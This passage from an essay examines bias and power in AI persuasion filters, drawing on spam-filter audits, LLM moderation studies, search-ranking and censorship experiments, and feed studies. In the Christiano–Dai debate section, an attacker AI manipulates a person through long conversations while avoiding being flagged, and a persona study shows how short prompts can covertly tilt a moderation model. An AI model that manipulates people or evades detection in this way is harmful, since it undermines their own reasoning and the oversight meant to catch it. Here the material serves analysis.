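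A filter can therefore look much better in a test than it does in use. Majumdar and colleagues tested four recent models on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful. By the researchers' own labels, 87% to 88% of the posts the models flagged broke the rules. On 1,000 random posts, only 27 of which broke the rules, the figure fell to between 31% and 55%. Those results imply that the models wrongly flagged about 1.5% to 3.6% of the acceptable posts. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged none of the random posts, but it caught only 12% of the harmful ones. With so few harmful posts, all the figures from the random sample are rough.

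The models flagged none of another 1,000 posts, which came from verified news outlets, universities, governments and other organisations. This suggests that wrong flags fall mostly on people who don't write in the style of such organisations.

Error rates can also differ between political camps. Suppose two camps each send 10,000 messages, of which 1% are manipulative. One camp writes in capitals about betrayal and ruin, and the other writes like a policy briefing. The filter has no information about anyone's party, but it wrongly flags 3% of the first camp's legitimate messages and 1% of the second's.

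| | Camp that writes about ruin | Camp that writes briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 297 | 99 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 76% | 51% |
| Legitimate messages delivered | 9,603 | 9,801 |

The first camp loses 198 more legitimate messages than the second, though no one intends it. This loss is modest on its own, since 97% of the camp's legitimate messages still arrive. But a filter may give every copy of a text the same score, so one mistake about a mass mailing could block it for every subscriber. The operator might also notice that the filter blocks 3.9% of the first camp's messages and 1.9% of the second's, conclude that the first camp manipulates twice as much, and treat all its senders with more suspicion.

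Differences of this kind exist in real models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. A single threshold for everyone would therefore flag more messages written in African American English. The operator could raise the threshold for the group that suffers more errors, but it would have to sort senders by dialect or politics, and it would miss more of the real manipulation from that group. Keeping one threshold avoids the sorting but accepts the unequal errors, which is also a political decision.

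### The 2020 audit of campaign email

The fullest evidence that a mass filter can treat political camps differently comes from spam filters. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment they ran at North Carolina State University during the 2020 US election. They opened 102 email accounts, 34 each with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and gave the invented owners different ages, genders and ethnicities. They subscribed the accounts to the campaigns of two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

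The main results come from 66 accounts that the researchers left untouched. Gmail marked 67.6% of right-wing campaign emails as spam and 8.2% of left-wing ones. Outlook marked 75.4% of right-wing emails as spam and 95.8% of left-wing ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for left-wing emails than for right-wing ones. The account owner's age, gender and ethnicity made no difference. Gmail's spam rate for right-wing emails rose as the election approached, and its rate for each side tended to be higher in weeks when that side sent more.

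The same campaigns emailed accounts on all three services. If right-wing emails had looked more like spam, Outlook and Yahoo should also have marked them as spam more often than left-wing emails, as Gmail did.

Iqbal and colleagues then checked whether the gaps remained among similar emails. They used propensity score matching, a statistical method for comparing groups when a controlled experiment is impossible. For each service, they used a model to estimate from an email's features how likely it was to come from the side that the service treated worse. They paired each email from that side with one from the other side that had nearly the same estimate, dropped unpaired emails, and compared the spam rates of the two matched groups. They did this once using ten formatting features, such as length, readability, capital letters, links and images, and six more times using the vocabulary of particular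 subjects, such as fundraising or political issues.

Most of the gaps stayed close to their original size. Gmail's gap narrowed by about 17 points for emails on campaigns and events and by about 16 for those on political issues, but it still exceeded 40 points. It narrowed because Gmail had sent to spam almost every right-wing email about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina or the "radical left", and there were few left-wing emails on those topics to pair with them.

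The researchers used the other 36 accounts to test how users' actions affected the filters. Opening every email changed very little on any service, but moving emails between folders had a large effect on Gmail.

| Gmail accounts | Left-wing emails sent to spam | Right-wing emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After moving all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
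| After moving all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Each of these tests used only four Gmail accounts, but the changes were very large, which suggests that a determined user could mostly correct Gmail's lean. Outlook and Yahoo barely responded when the researchers moved spam to the inbox, and their lean to the right grew slightly. Iqbal and colleagues found no action they could recommend for reducing the bias on every service, and they point out that people seldom open their spam folders. If a persuasion filter deleted messages, users would have no folder to check.

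A lawsuit and an official letter to Google followed the audit, but the audit cannot show why Gmail treated the two sides so differently. Iqbal and colleagues could not see how the filters worked, and they had no reason to believe the companies had set out to influence voters. They suggest that the filters may have learned from people who marked certain campaigns' emails as spam. The matching could not test this because it compared the emails themselves, not each sender's history, such as how many recipients had complained. It also ignored the campaigns' mail servers. The researchers thought no filter would penalise a large marketing company's servers, but the two parties relied partly on different companies. Deliberate bias, many spam complaints or careless mailing practices could each have produced similar figures.

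### Bias in AI moderators

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to language models as Google's Perspective, a widely used scorer of toxic comments, goes out of service. In principle, a language model can take account of context and avoid some of the older filters' mistakes. Chance and Chang tested four moderation models and four general models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. None of the models reliably agreed with the community, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

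Reclaimed slurs are a hard case, and most of the models in that test date from 2024. Newer and larger models do better, though unevenly. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity to a text could change whether a model classified it as hate speech, but larger models were more robust. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but results for Arabic and Hindi written in Roman letters stayed close to chance. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

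Political bias can be much harder to detect, because it may not affect a model's overall accuracy. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer a political questionnaire while playing 200,000 invented characters. For each model, they picked 400 characters with extreme views and had the model judge the same content as each character. The roles hardly changed accuracy on general hate speech. One model scored 80.8% without a role and 81.3% with one.

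The roles mattered far more for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset counts as hateful. The largest model flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals when it played left-wing characters and 51.0% when it played right-wing ones. For attacks on right-wingers, the figures were 63.1% and 75.9%. Civelli and colleagues chose extreme characters to make the effect visible. An operator could tilt a filter by adding a short character description to its prompt, and a standard accuracy test would probably miss it, though nobody has shown that a real operator does this.

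A model can also have a political lean before the operator adds anything. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with one from OpenAI on 1,360 queries about subjects politically sensitive in China. The DeepSeek model refused more of the queries about political movements, leaders and human rights. However, a model's own lean is difficult to measure. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on standard questionnaires. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models shifted right eight times as far as they shifted left for a progressive Democrat. If filters behave the same way, one that knows its user's politics might judge the same message differently for each recipient, and an auditor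 with a blank account would not see what real users see.

Most of these studies concern hate speech, and there is less direct evidence about manipulation detectors. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that generative models cannot yet identify persuasion techniques reproducibly. If so, a filter that relies on such a model might pass a leaflet one day and reject it the next.

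### Could a very capable filter tell the difference?

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued online about whether better AI would solve this problem. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training models on human feedback, and Dai is a cryptographer who writes about AI risk.

Christiano argued that recognising manipulation should take about as much skill as producing it. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a thousand messages and sends the one most likely to make Christiano act for reasons he would not endorse. To choose it, the AI must predict how he will react. A defender with an equally good AI can read the message, make the same prediction, and warn him or hold the message back. Besides filtering, Christiano imagined senders paying deposits or accepting legal liability, so that an attack would cost them something even if the defender noticed it late or only some of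 the time.

Dai asked about a slower attack. The attacker tells an AI to hold normal conversations with Christiano, perhaps for a very long time, so that he comes to believe some moral theory and spreads it to his friends, while minimizing the risk of being flagged. The defender can predict that these conversations will change Christiano's mind, but a good argument would change it too. Dai thought that telling the attack apart from a good argument might require knowing which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth in philosophy, a problem that nobody has solved.

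Dai then sketched a filter that would model what each person would naturally say and treat anything unexpected as a sign that an attacker had influenced them. If someone honestly reached an unusual moral view, their own AI might warn them that expressing it would raise their risk of being blocked. People would say what the filters predicted, and moral progress would depend more on those predictions than on anyone's thinking. Mistakes could become permanent, because a person who proposed a better filter would be hard to distinguish from an attacker trying to weaken the current one.

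Christiano replied that he would rather judge the effects of a message than guess whether its sender had been compromised. He also thought that a persistent attacker would show a pattern, since the errors would keep pushing in the same direction. Suppose an honest person who is undecided about a theory writes messages that favour it half the time. An attacker drafts five such messages each time and sends a favourable one if there is one, which happens 31 times out of 32. One favourable message is weak evidence of an attack, but the attacker is more than 700 times as likely as the undecided person to send ten in a row. However, a sincere believer in the theory would also send ten in a row, so the pattern shows only that someone is arguing for one side, which is normal.

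Christiano accepted that the defender may not know whether the selection is slanted or the honest arguments favour one side, because the defender sees only the draft that arrives while the attacker sees them all. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on things that other people knew and the user and their AI did not. He hoped that people would postpone deep moral questions until the most dangerous period of technological change was over, but he worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere.

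The evidence gives each of them some support. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites three 2024 studies in which language models were much worse than purpose-trained classifiers at identifying propaganda techniques. The studies do little to weaken Christiano's argument, because those models are now long out of date and he was assuming a defender as capable as the attacker. But the studies do point to a gap in his argument. The classifiers had learned what counts as propaganda from human labels, and a defender can't learn that just by predicting how a message will affect its reader.

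Context is an easier problem. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message suggests grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. As Christiano would expect, a capable filter could tell these apart if it knew who the sender was, but it would have to know a lot about the family.

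On Dai's side, *The Hidden Puppet Master* mentions a finding by Hewitt and colleagues that AI systems shift political opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length with balanced information. If that is generally true, a filter can't identify manipulation from the direction people's beliefs move. The finding also makes some AI persuasion look less alarming.

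Dai's prediction that errors would become permanent also depends on most people using filters with similar expectations, and on those filters blocking messages rather than adding notes to them. If users could easily see what had been blocked, or if rival filters disagreed, an unusual view could still reach people.

Christiano is probably right about scams, threats and false claims, because most people will agree they were being tricked once someone explains how. There is no such test for arguments about values, and a more capable defender would not provide one. Operators who limit their filters to fraud and deception therefore need to make far fewer contestable judgements than operators who also try to protect people's moral and political views.

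### What senders stop writing

Even filters less advanced than Dai's could lead people to censor themselves, because anyone who depends on a filter to reach an audience has a reason to guess what it will pass. A charity may drop a false deadline from its appeal, which would be welcome. But it may also drop a true statement that children will die this winter, because it can't be sure which sentence raised the appeal's manipulation score.

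Chance and Chang note that OpenAI's moderation service publishes its categories but not the score at which a text becomes a violation. A cautious writer who doesn't know this threshold will avoid even some wording that the filter would allow. Publishing the threshold would help honest writers, but it would also help attackers, who could use AI to test thousands of drafts against the filter. Most honest people write one draft, so secrecy may restrict them more than it restricts a well-equipped manipulator.

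The pressure would also be unequal. Suppose senders paid a £10 deposit on each message and lost it if the filter flagged the message, a crude version of Christiano's proposal. In the earlier example, the camp with a 3% false positive rate would lose an average of 30p per legitimate message and the other camp 10p, or £300,000 and £100,000 over a million legitimate messages. The first camp could save most of the difference by writing more like the second. Speakers of African American English could also have to choose between losing more deposits and changing how they write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when models corrected the dialect and wanted to decide for themselves when a model used it.

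None of these audits measures self-censorship, and the operator's records would tend to obscure it. As senders learned to avoid phrases that might be blocked, the filter would wrongly block fewer messages, and its error rate would appear to improve. If the operator then retrained the filter on recent messages, few legitimate ones would contain those phrases, and the filter might treat the phrases as stronger signs of manipulation than before.

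## How leaving things out changes beliefs, in theory and in experiments

A filter's mistakes and leanings give its operator power only if the missing messages would have changed what people believe. Often they would not have, because someone who never receives a leaflet about the tram, for example, may hear the same argument from a neighbour. Removing messages should matter most to people who learn nearly everything about a subject through one channel.

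### The epistemic funnel

*Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels* (Miller, 2022) describes a person as being in an epistemic funnel when a single company or individual selects a large majority of the information they get on some subject. People may enter a funnel on purpose, out of loyalty to a newspaper or channel, or by accident. Miller describes someone with no interest in politics who joins a social network to see friends' holiday photos, comes across some political posts there and doesn't look for political information elsewhere. Another person might follow a television programme and two newspapers without knowing that one owner coordinates all three. Users of rival browsers that share a blocklist are in a similar position. A state can also use a funnel, as Russia's did with the news aggregator Yandex News.

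Miller, a law professor, tries to explain what would be wrong with using a funnel to change people's minds. Miller defines power over someone as the ability to get them to do something they would not otherwise have done by subverting their agency, which is their ability to set goals, make plans and carry them out. A threat subverts agency, but a good argument does not, because the listener weighs it and may reject it. Miller argues that hiding one side of a question is closer to a threat. To form a justified belief on an unsettled question, people need to hear roughly equal amounts from those who hold each view, including the arguments that each side finds most persuasive. A company that can change someone's beliefs by preventing this has what Miller calls skewing power.

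Skewing power is an ability, so a company can have it without ever using it. Miller imagines a man called Bolivar who hates politics and asks his aunt about the candidates every election day. She has power over him even if she has always been fair, because nothing stops her from giving him the best arguments for her favourites and the worst arguments for their opponents. On this view, an operator's honest record doesn't constrain it either, because a constraint has to make skewing impossible or give the operator something to lose by it.

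The operator of a filter can have power over people even if they chose the filter and can leave it. Miller gives the example of a politician who asks an intern for arguments in favour of a bill. If the intern supplies only those, the intern has no power, because the politician asked for the slant. But if there are several versions of the bill and the intern secretly supplies arguments for only one, the intern does have power, because the politician did not ask for that. People who ask a filter to remove manipulation but let its operator define manipulation are in much the same position. Miller compares a user who could leave to someone in a locked room who does not notice that the key is within reach. Personalised filtering makes the key harder to find. If a journal sends everyone the same issue, a few readers will probably spot a slant, but nobody sees more than one of a platform's millions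 of individual feeds.

Miller's account fits deliberate skewing better than accidents, because under it an act is an exercise of power only if the person intends to change someone else's beliefs or actions. The gap that Iqbal and colleagues found in Gmail's treatment of campaign email would not qualify unless somebody at Google had intended it, though voters would have missed the same emails either way.

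### Ten reports and a silent filter

A simple calculation shows how much omission alone can change a careful reader's beliefs. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of being harmful, and ten researchers study it independently and publish honest reports. Each report has a 60% chance of being negative if the policy is harmful, and a 40% chance if it is harmless. Six reports are negative and four are positive.

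Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Each negative report multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each positive report multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3, so a negative and a positive report cancel out. Six negative and four positive reports leave two negative ones, so the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%.

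If a filter silently drops each negative report with a probability of one half, and in this case drops three, the reader receives three negative reports and four positive ones, all of them true. The reader's conclusion depends on how much they know about the filter.

| Reader | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sees all ten reports | 1.5⁶ × (2/3)⁴ = 2.25 | 69% |
| Sees seven and is unaware of the filter | 1.5³ × (2/3)⁴ = 0.67 | 40% |
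| Sees seven and knows the rule, but not how many reports are missing | (12/7)³ × (16/21)⁴ = 1.70 | 63% |
| Sees seven and knows both the rule and the number missing | 1.5⁶ × (2/3)⁴ = 2.25 | 69% |

The third reader adjusts the weight of each report to account for the filter. If the policy is harmful, 60% of reports are negative and half of those get through, so a report has a 0.3 chance of being negative and visible and a 0.4 chance of being positive and visible. Three sevenths of visible reports are then negative. If the policy is harmless, the chances are 0.2 and 0.6, so only a quarter of visible reports are negative. A visible negative report therefore multiplies the odds that the policy is harmful by (3/7) / (1/4), or 12/7, which is more than before. A visible positive report multiplies them by (4/7) / (3/4), or 16/21, so it reassures the reader less than before. This assumes that the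 reader learns nothing from the total number of reports that arrive. The fourth reader can infer that the three missing reports are negative, because the filter drops only negative reports.

The unaware reader has gone from thinking the policy is probably harmful to thinking it is probably harmless, without reading anything false. Knowing the rule for withholding reports corrects most of this error, but knowing only that three were withheld corrects none of it, because a reader who thinks they were removed at random will stay at 40%. Requiring operators to disclose only how much they withhold may therefore not correct readers' beliefs.

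Reading more reports does not help a reader who is unaware of the filter. Suppose there are 100 reports on a policy, 60 of them negative, and the filter drops 30 of the negative ones. Someone who saw all 100 would be 99.97% sure that the policy was harmful. Someone who saw only the remaining 70, but knew the filter's rule, would be 99.5% sure even without knowing how many reports it had dropped. The unaware reader would put the chance of harm at 1.7%. Over many reports, not knowing how many are missing hardly matters, but a reader who doesn't know the rule becomes steadily more confident of the wrong answer.

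The example also raises a problem for Miller's standard of rough balance. An operator who delivered four positive and four negative reports would leave the reader at 50%, although the full evidence supports 69%. Miller proposes balance as a default for hearing advocates on contested questions, and exempts matters on which experts agree. But an operator who applied it to research findings would leave readers less certain than they should be whenever the evidence favoured one side.

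### Readers who expect omissions

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) considers a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it, and a sceptical buyer who knows the seller has an interest in the sale and assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out. The seller of the best product will prove its quality. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller's product is not the best, so the seller of the second best gains by proving its quality too. The same reasoning applies to every seller except the worst, who has nothing to gain, so buyers learn the quality of every product.

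This works only if the buyer knows what the seller wants and what the seller could have shown. The fourth reader in the table knows both. Most users of a persuasion filter would know neither, and could not safely assume the worst about everything it blocked, because much of that would be real fraud. Milgrom and Roberts also show that competition between informants with opposed interests can bring out the relevant facts even if the person deciding is naive. That result is encouraging for open debate, but it requires each side to be able to reach the audience, which the operator of a dominant filter can prevent.

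Readers can know exactly how information was selected for them and still act as the person who selected it wishes. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate, but must commit to the method in advance and report the result truthfully. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more by choosing a method that incriminates all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people per 100 defendants. The judge knows the method, correctly concludes that each of these 60 people is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts them all.

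Nobody has deceived the judge, whose average belief across the 100 defendants is still 30%. The prosecutor has only rearranged the information so that more cases just pass the threshold for conviction. An operator who published a filtering rule and stuck to it could do something similar to voters who had no other source, if the operator knew roughly how much convincing they needed. Publishing the rule stops the operator from shifting the average belief of people who understand it, as the silent filter shifted the unaware reader's, but the operator can still change what they decide.

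Real audiences vary in how much convincing they need. *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* (2022), by Anton Kolotilin, Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk, covers such audiences and applies the results to governments that censor the media. Suppose most citizens need a moderate amount of good news before they will support the government, and few need very little or a great deal. The government's best policy is then to reveal its exact performance when that falls below some cutoff, and otherwise to reveal only that it is above the cutoff. Say performance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the cutoff is 40. If performance were 20, citizens would learn the exact figure. If it were 45, they would learn only that it was above 40 and would assume it was 70, the average of the range from 40 to 100.

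The censor lets the worst news out because hiding it would make citizens think less of the government whenever they heard nothing. Mediocre performances would then no longer look better for being hidden along with good ones. The same paper finds that the censor reveals less when the audience is easier to win over. A trusted operator may therefore have more reason to hide things than a distrusted one.

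All these models assume that people reason perfectly about what they are not shown. Real people seem to do so only sometimes. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) cites a laboratory study by Benjamin Enke in which people formed biased beliefs because they neglected what was missing from their information. It also cites a study by Chiang and Knight in which American voters discounted what they read in outlets with a known bias.

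### Search rankings

The best-known experiments on how a gatekeeper can influence voters concern the order of search results. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson report five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they preferred, researched the election on an imitation search engine, and then stated a preference again. Some saw pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results, and others saw pages favouring a rival. In the American experiments the candidates were Australian politicians whom participants hardly knew, while the Indian experiment took place during a real election. According to a summary by AcaWiki, a site that describes academic papers, 75% of the laboratory participants did not detect the bias,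 nor did 91.4% of those in the national online experiment and 99.5% of those in India.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig argues that their measure greatly exaggerates the effect. They counted the favoured candidate's supporters in each group before and after the search, combined the groups, and reported the percentage increase. In the first experiment, two groups of 34 people saw results biased towards opposing candidates. The favoured candidate went from 8 supporters to 22 in one group and from 23 to 24 in the other. Their measure combines these into a rise from 31 to 46, or 48%. A real search engine could favour only one of the two candidates, and the size of the shift would depend heavily on which one.

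Zweig calculates that rankings in the Indian experiment, where voters already knew the three candidates, moved between 2% and 4% of all participants to the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson's often-quoted figure of 20% also comes from India, but it excludes people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein has also quoted a figure of 80%, but it comes from one of many demographic groups they examined, so chance probably inflated it.

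Even after Zweig's criticism, the effect remains large for candidates whom nobody knows. In the national online experiment, 25% of one group moved to candidate A when the ranking favoured her, and 13% of another moved to candidate B when it favoured him. In a control group that saw mixed results, 6% moved to A. Compared with that control group, each ranking moved about 19% of participants toward the candidate it favoured (25 minus 6 for A, 13 plus 6 for B). People with almost no other information were easy to sway, as one would expect in an epistemic funnel. The Indian voters, who had lived through a campaign, moved much less.

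*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) repeated the design with 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on the question they were asked to research. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. Like the earlier percentages, these are relative to the number who chose the favoured view at the start, not to all participants. On artificial intelligence, that number rose from 124 to 155 among 246 people, an increase equal to 13% of participants. Search results hostile to artificial intelligence moved opinion about four times as far as friendly ones did. The data date from 2016. Epstein led both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

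In Epstein and Li's account of the 2015 online experiment, the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted further on average than those who did not. This should worry anyone who relies on scepticism for protection. Those who noticed may simply have been the people who read most closely, but noticing the slant did not enable them to correct for it as the third reader in the table does.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of search results changes opinions by itself. Earlier experiments had usually filled the first page with one viewpoint, so people saw that viewpoint first and also saw more of it. Draws and colleagues gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, with five results on each side, and varied only the order. After at least two minutes of searching, 70% of participants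 had changed their opinion by a point or more on a seven-point scale, but those who saw a heavily biased order changed no more than those who saw a mixed one. In a statistical test, the data supported order having no effect about eight and a half times as strongly as it having one. An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they examined.

Participants in this study spread their clicks more evenly down the page than search users normally do, and over half of them were looking at the same question, whether obesity is a disease. Order may matter more to a hurried user who opens only the top result. But if the mix of views changes people's minds, rather than the order, a filter that removes items can influence beliefs more directly than a search engine that only rearranges them.

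Effects of this kind probably grow less with each further exposure. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, had 1,321 people make three searches each on a debated topic, and most of the change in attitudes came with the first search. An operator who influenced what people saw when they first heard of a proposal might therefore achieve more than one who interfered throughout the campaign.

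The experiments show how biased rankings could affect people who agree to research an election. They do not show whether Google's rankings favour particular candidates or how many undecided voters use them to choose, so they cannot support Epstein's claim in ProMarket that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections.

### Lifting the filter in Beijing

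Chen and Yang's experiment comes closest to removing a filter from people who had lived behind one. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave university students in Beijing free software to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. The 2018 working paper describes 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the 2019 published version by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives roughly 1,400.

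Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half the students never used the software, and fewer than 5% of those without further encouragement used it to read foreign news. Chen and Yang also encouraged some students for four months, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that offered small cash prizes. These students' time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

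Their beliefs changed along with their reading. According to SCCEI, they were 42.4% more likely to know about protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement, and their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower. They also became more pessimistic about the economy, which Chen and Yang measured in a way that rewarded honest predictions. Across all outcomes combined, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The effect was largest among students with few other sources of uncensored information.

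This is strong evidence that omission had shaped what the students believed, but the test was imperfect because the encouraged students read Western newspapers, which make their own choices of subject and emphasis. Some of the change may reflect those choices rather than exposure to what the censors had removed. Chen and Yang conclude that although the students knew censorship existed, they could not fully correct for it.

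The low demand for foreign news is at least as important for persuasion filters. People who have never read the missing material have little idea what it is worth, so they do not look for it. Allcott and colleagues found something similar when they paid Google users to try Bing. Students also learn little censored news from friends. Those whose roommate read foreign news regularly and knew about a censored event were 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly, which Chen and Yang calculate is far too little to inform most students. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

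### Social media feeds

Experiments on social media have produced much less consistent results. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The switch considerably changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on how polarised they were.

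A companion experiment by Guess and colleagues was closer to a filter because it removed reshared posts, which cut the amount of political news in users' feeds. Users knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. However, the removal did not target either political side. If a filter drops good and bad news about a policy equally, the remaining reports still lead readers to the right conclusion on average, only with less certainty.

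The X experiment in 2023 found effects that the Meta studies had not found. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Switching these people to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence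 interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching people from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record what some participants saw under each setting. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and posts by political activists 27% more likely. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so those activists would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched back. This change in whom people follow could explain why turning an algorithm off achieves so little on X, and perhaps on Facebook as well.

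The main result rests on only about 1,200 people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The algorithm both demoted the news and added posts from accounts people did not follow, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift came from the demotion.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, reports an experiment that more closely resembles a persuasion filter. The researchers gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to score posts for hostility to the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, the extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and up others'. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point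 scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. The same software produced both the warming, which many people would welcome, and the cooling, and the researchers did not need X's permission or help.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's opinions about current events, but no effect on which party they identified with or how they felt about the two parties, which matches the Meta results. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasting several weeks. An operator who wanted to stop a tram line would not need to change anybody's party, so opinions about current events are the more relevant measure here.

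A filter's effect also depends on which way it slants content. X's algorithm favoured conservative content for both Democrats and Republicans, whereas a chronological feed on Facebook changed the mix without slanting it the same way for everyone. Even on X, the shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. A slanted filter may therefore do more to strengthen the views of people who already lean its way than to convert those who disagree.

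The experiments also differ in how much else people knew. Americans researching Australian politicians had almost nothing but the search results, and their views changed a lot. The Beijing students with the fewest alternative sources changed most when they gained one. Indian voters during a campaign and Facebook users during a presidential election had plenty of other sources, and their views changed little or not at all. Miller's account roughly predicts this, since a funnel has less power when more information reaches people from outside it. The pattern also suggests that a persuasion filter would influence people more on local votes, minor offices and new proposals, which few people hear about elsewhere, than on famous candidates.

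Leaving a platform altogether has had effects that changing its feed did not. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving it before the 2020 election reduced self-reported support for Trump, though the result did not meet the statistical standard the researchers had set in advance. People who leave a platform lose both its ranking of posts and the accounts they follow. A filter that covers someone's mail, messages and browser could likewise remove a source from everything they read, even if they had chosen to follow it.

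Small effects can matter in a close two-way race. If 80% of voters used a filter, a quarter of those users researched the candidates through it, and it moved 3% of that quarter to one side, as the rankings did in India, the margin would shift by 1.2 percentage points.

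## How governments and parties gain influence over a filter

Any party would have a strong reason to influence a filter that could move a close election by a point, and a party in government has several ways to do it. The most open is to pass a law. A government can also attach conditions to a licence or make the operator liable for what it lets through, and the public can read those rules even if it can't see how the operator responds. The government can buy only from operators whose products it likes. It can start an investigation, which outsiders may hear about only if the target complains. Officials can also pressure an operator informally, known as jawboning, which may leave no trace beyond a phone call. A sympathetic owner or executive may comply without being asked.

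### Why one operator is cheaper to capture than ten

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat model a government that has performed badly and wants to keep this from voters. Several media outlets have proof. Each can publish it and earn money from the audience, or keep quiet in return for a benefit from the government, such as a favourable regulation. If all the others keep quiet, the last outlet could publish alone and take the whole audience for the story. The government therefore has to offer every outlet as much as it would earn from an exclusive, however small its usual share of the market.

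Capture pays if the cost of silencing every outlet is less than the value of staying in office. Let *n* be the number of outlets, *a* the value of an exclusive, *τ* the government's cost of delivering £1 of benefit, and *r* the value to the government of staying in office. The condition is

*n* × *τ* × *a* < *r*.

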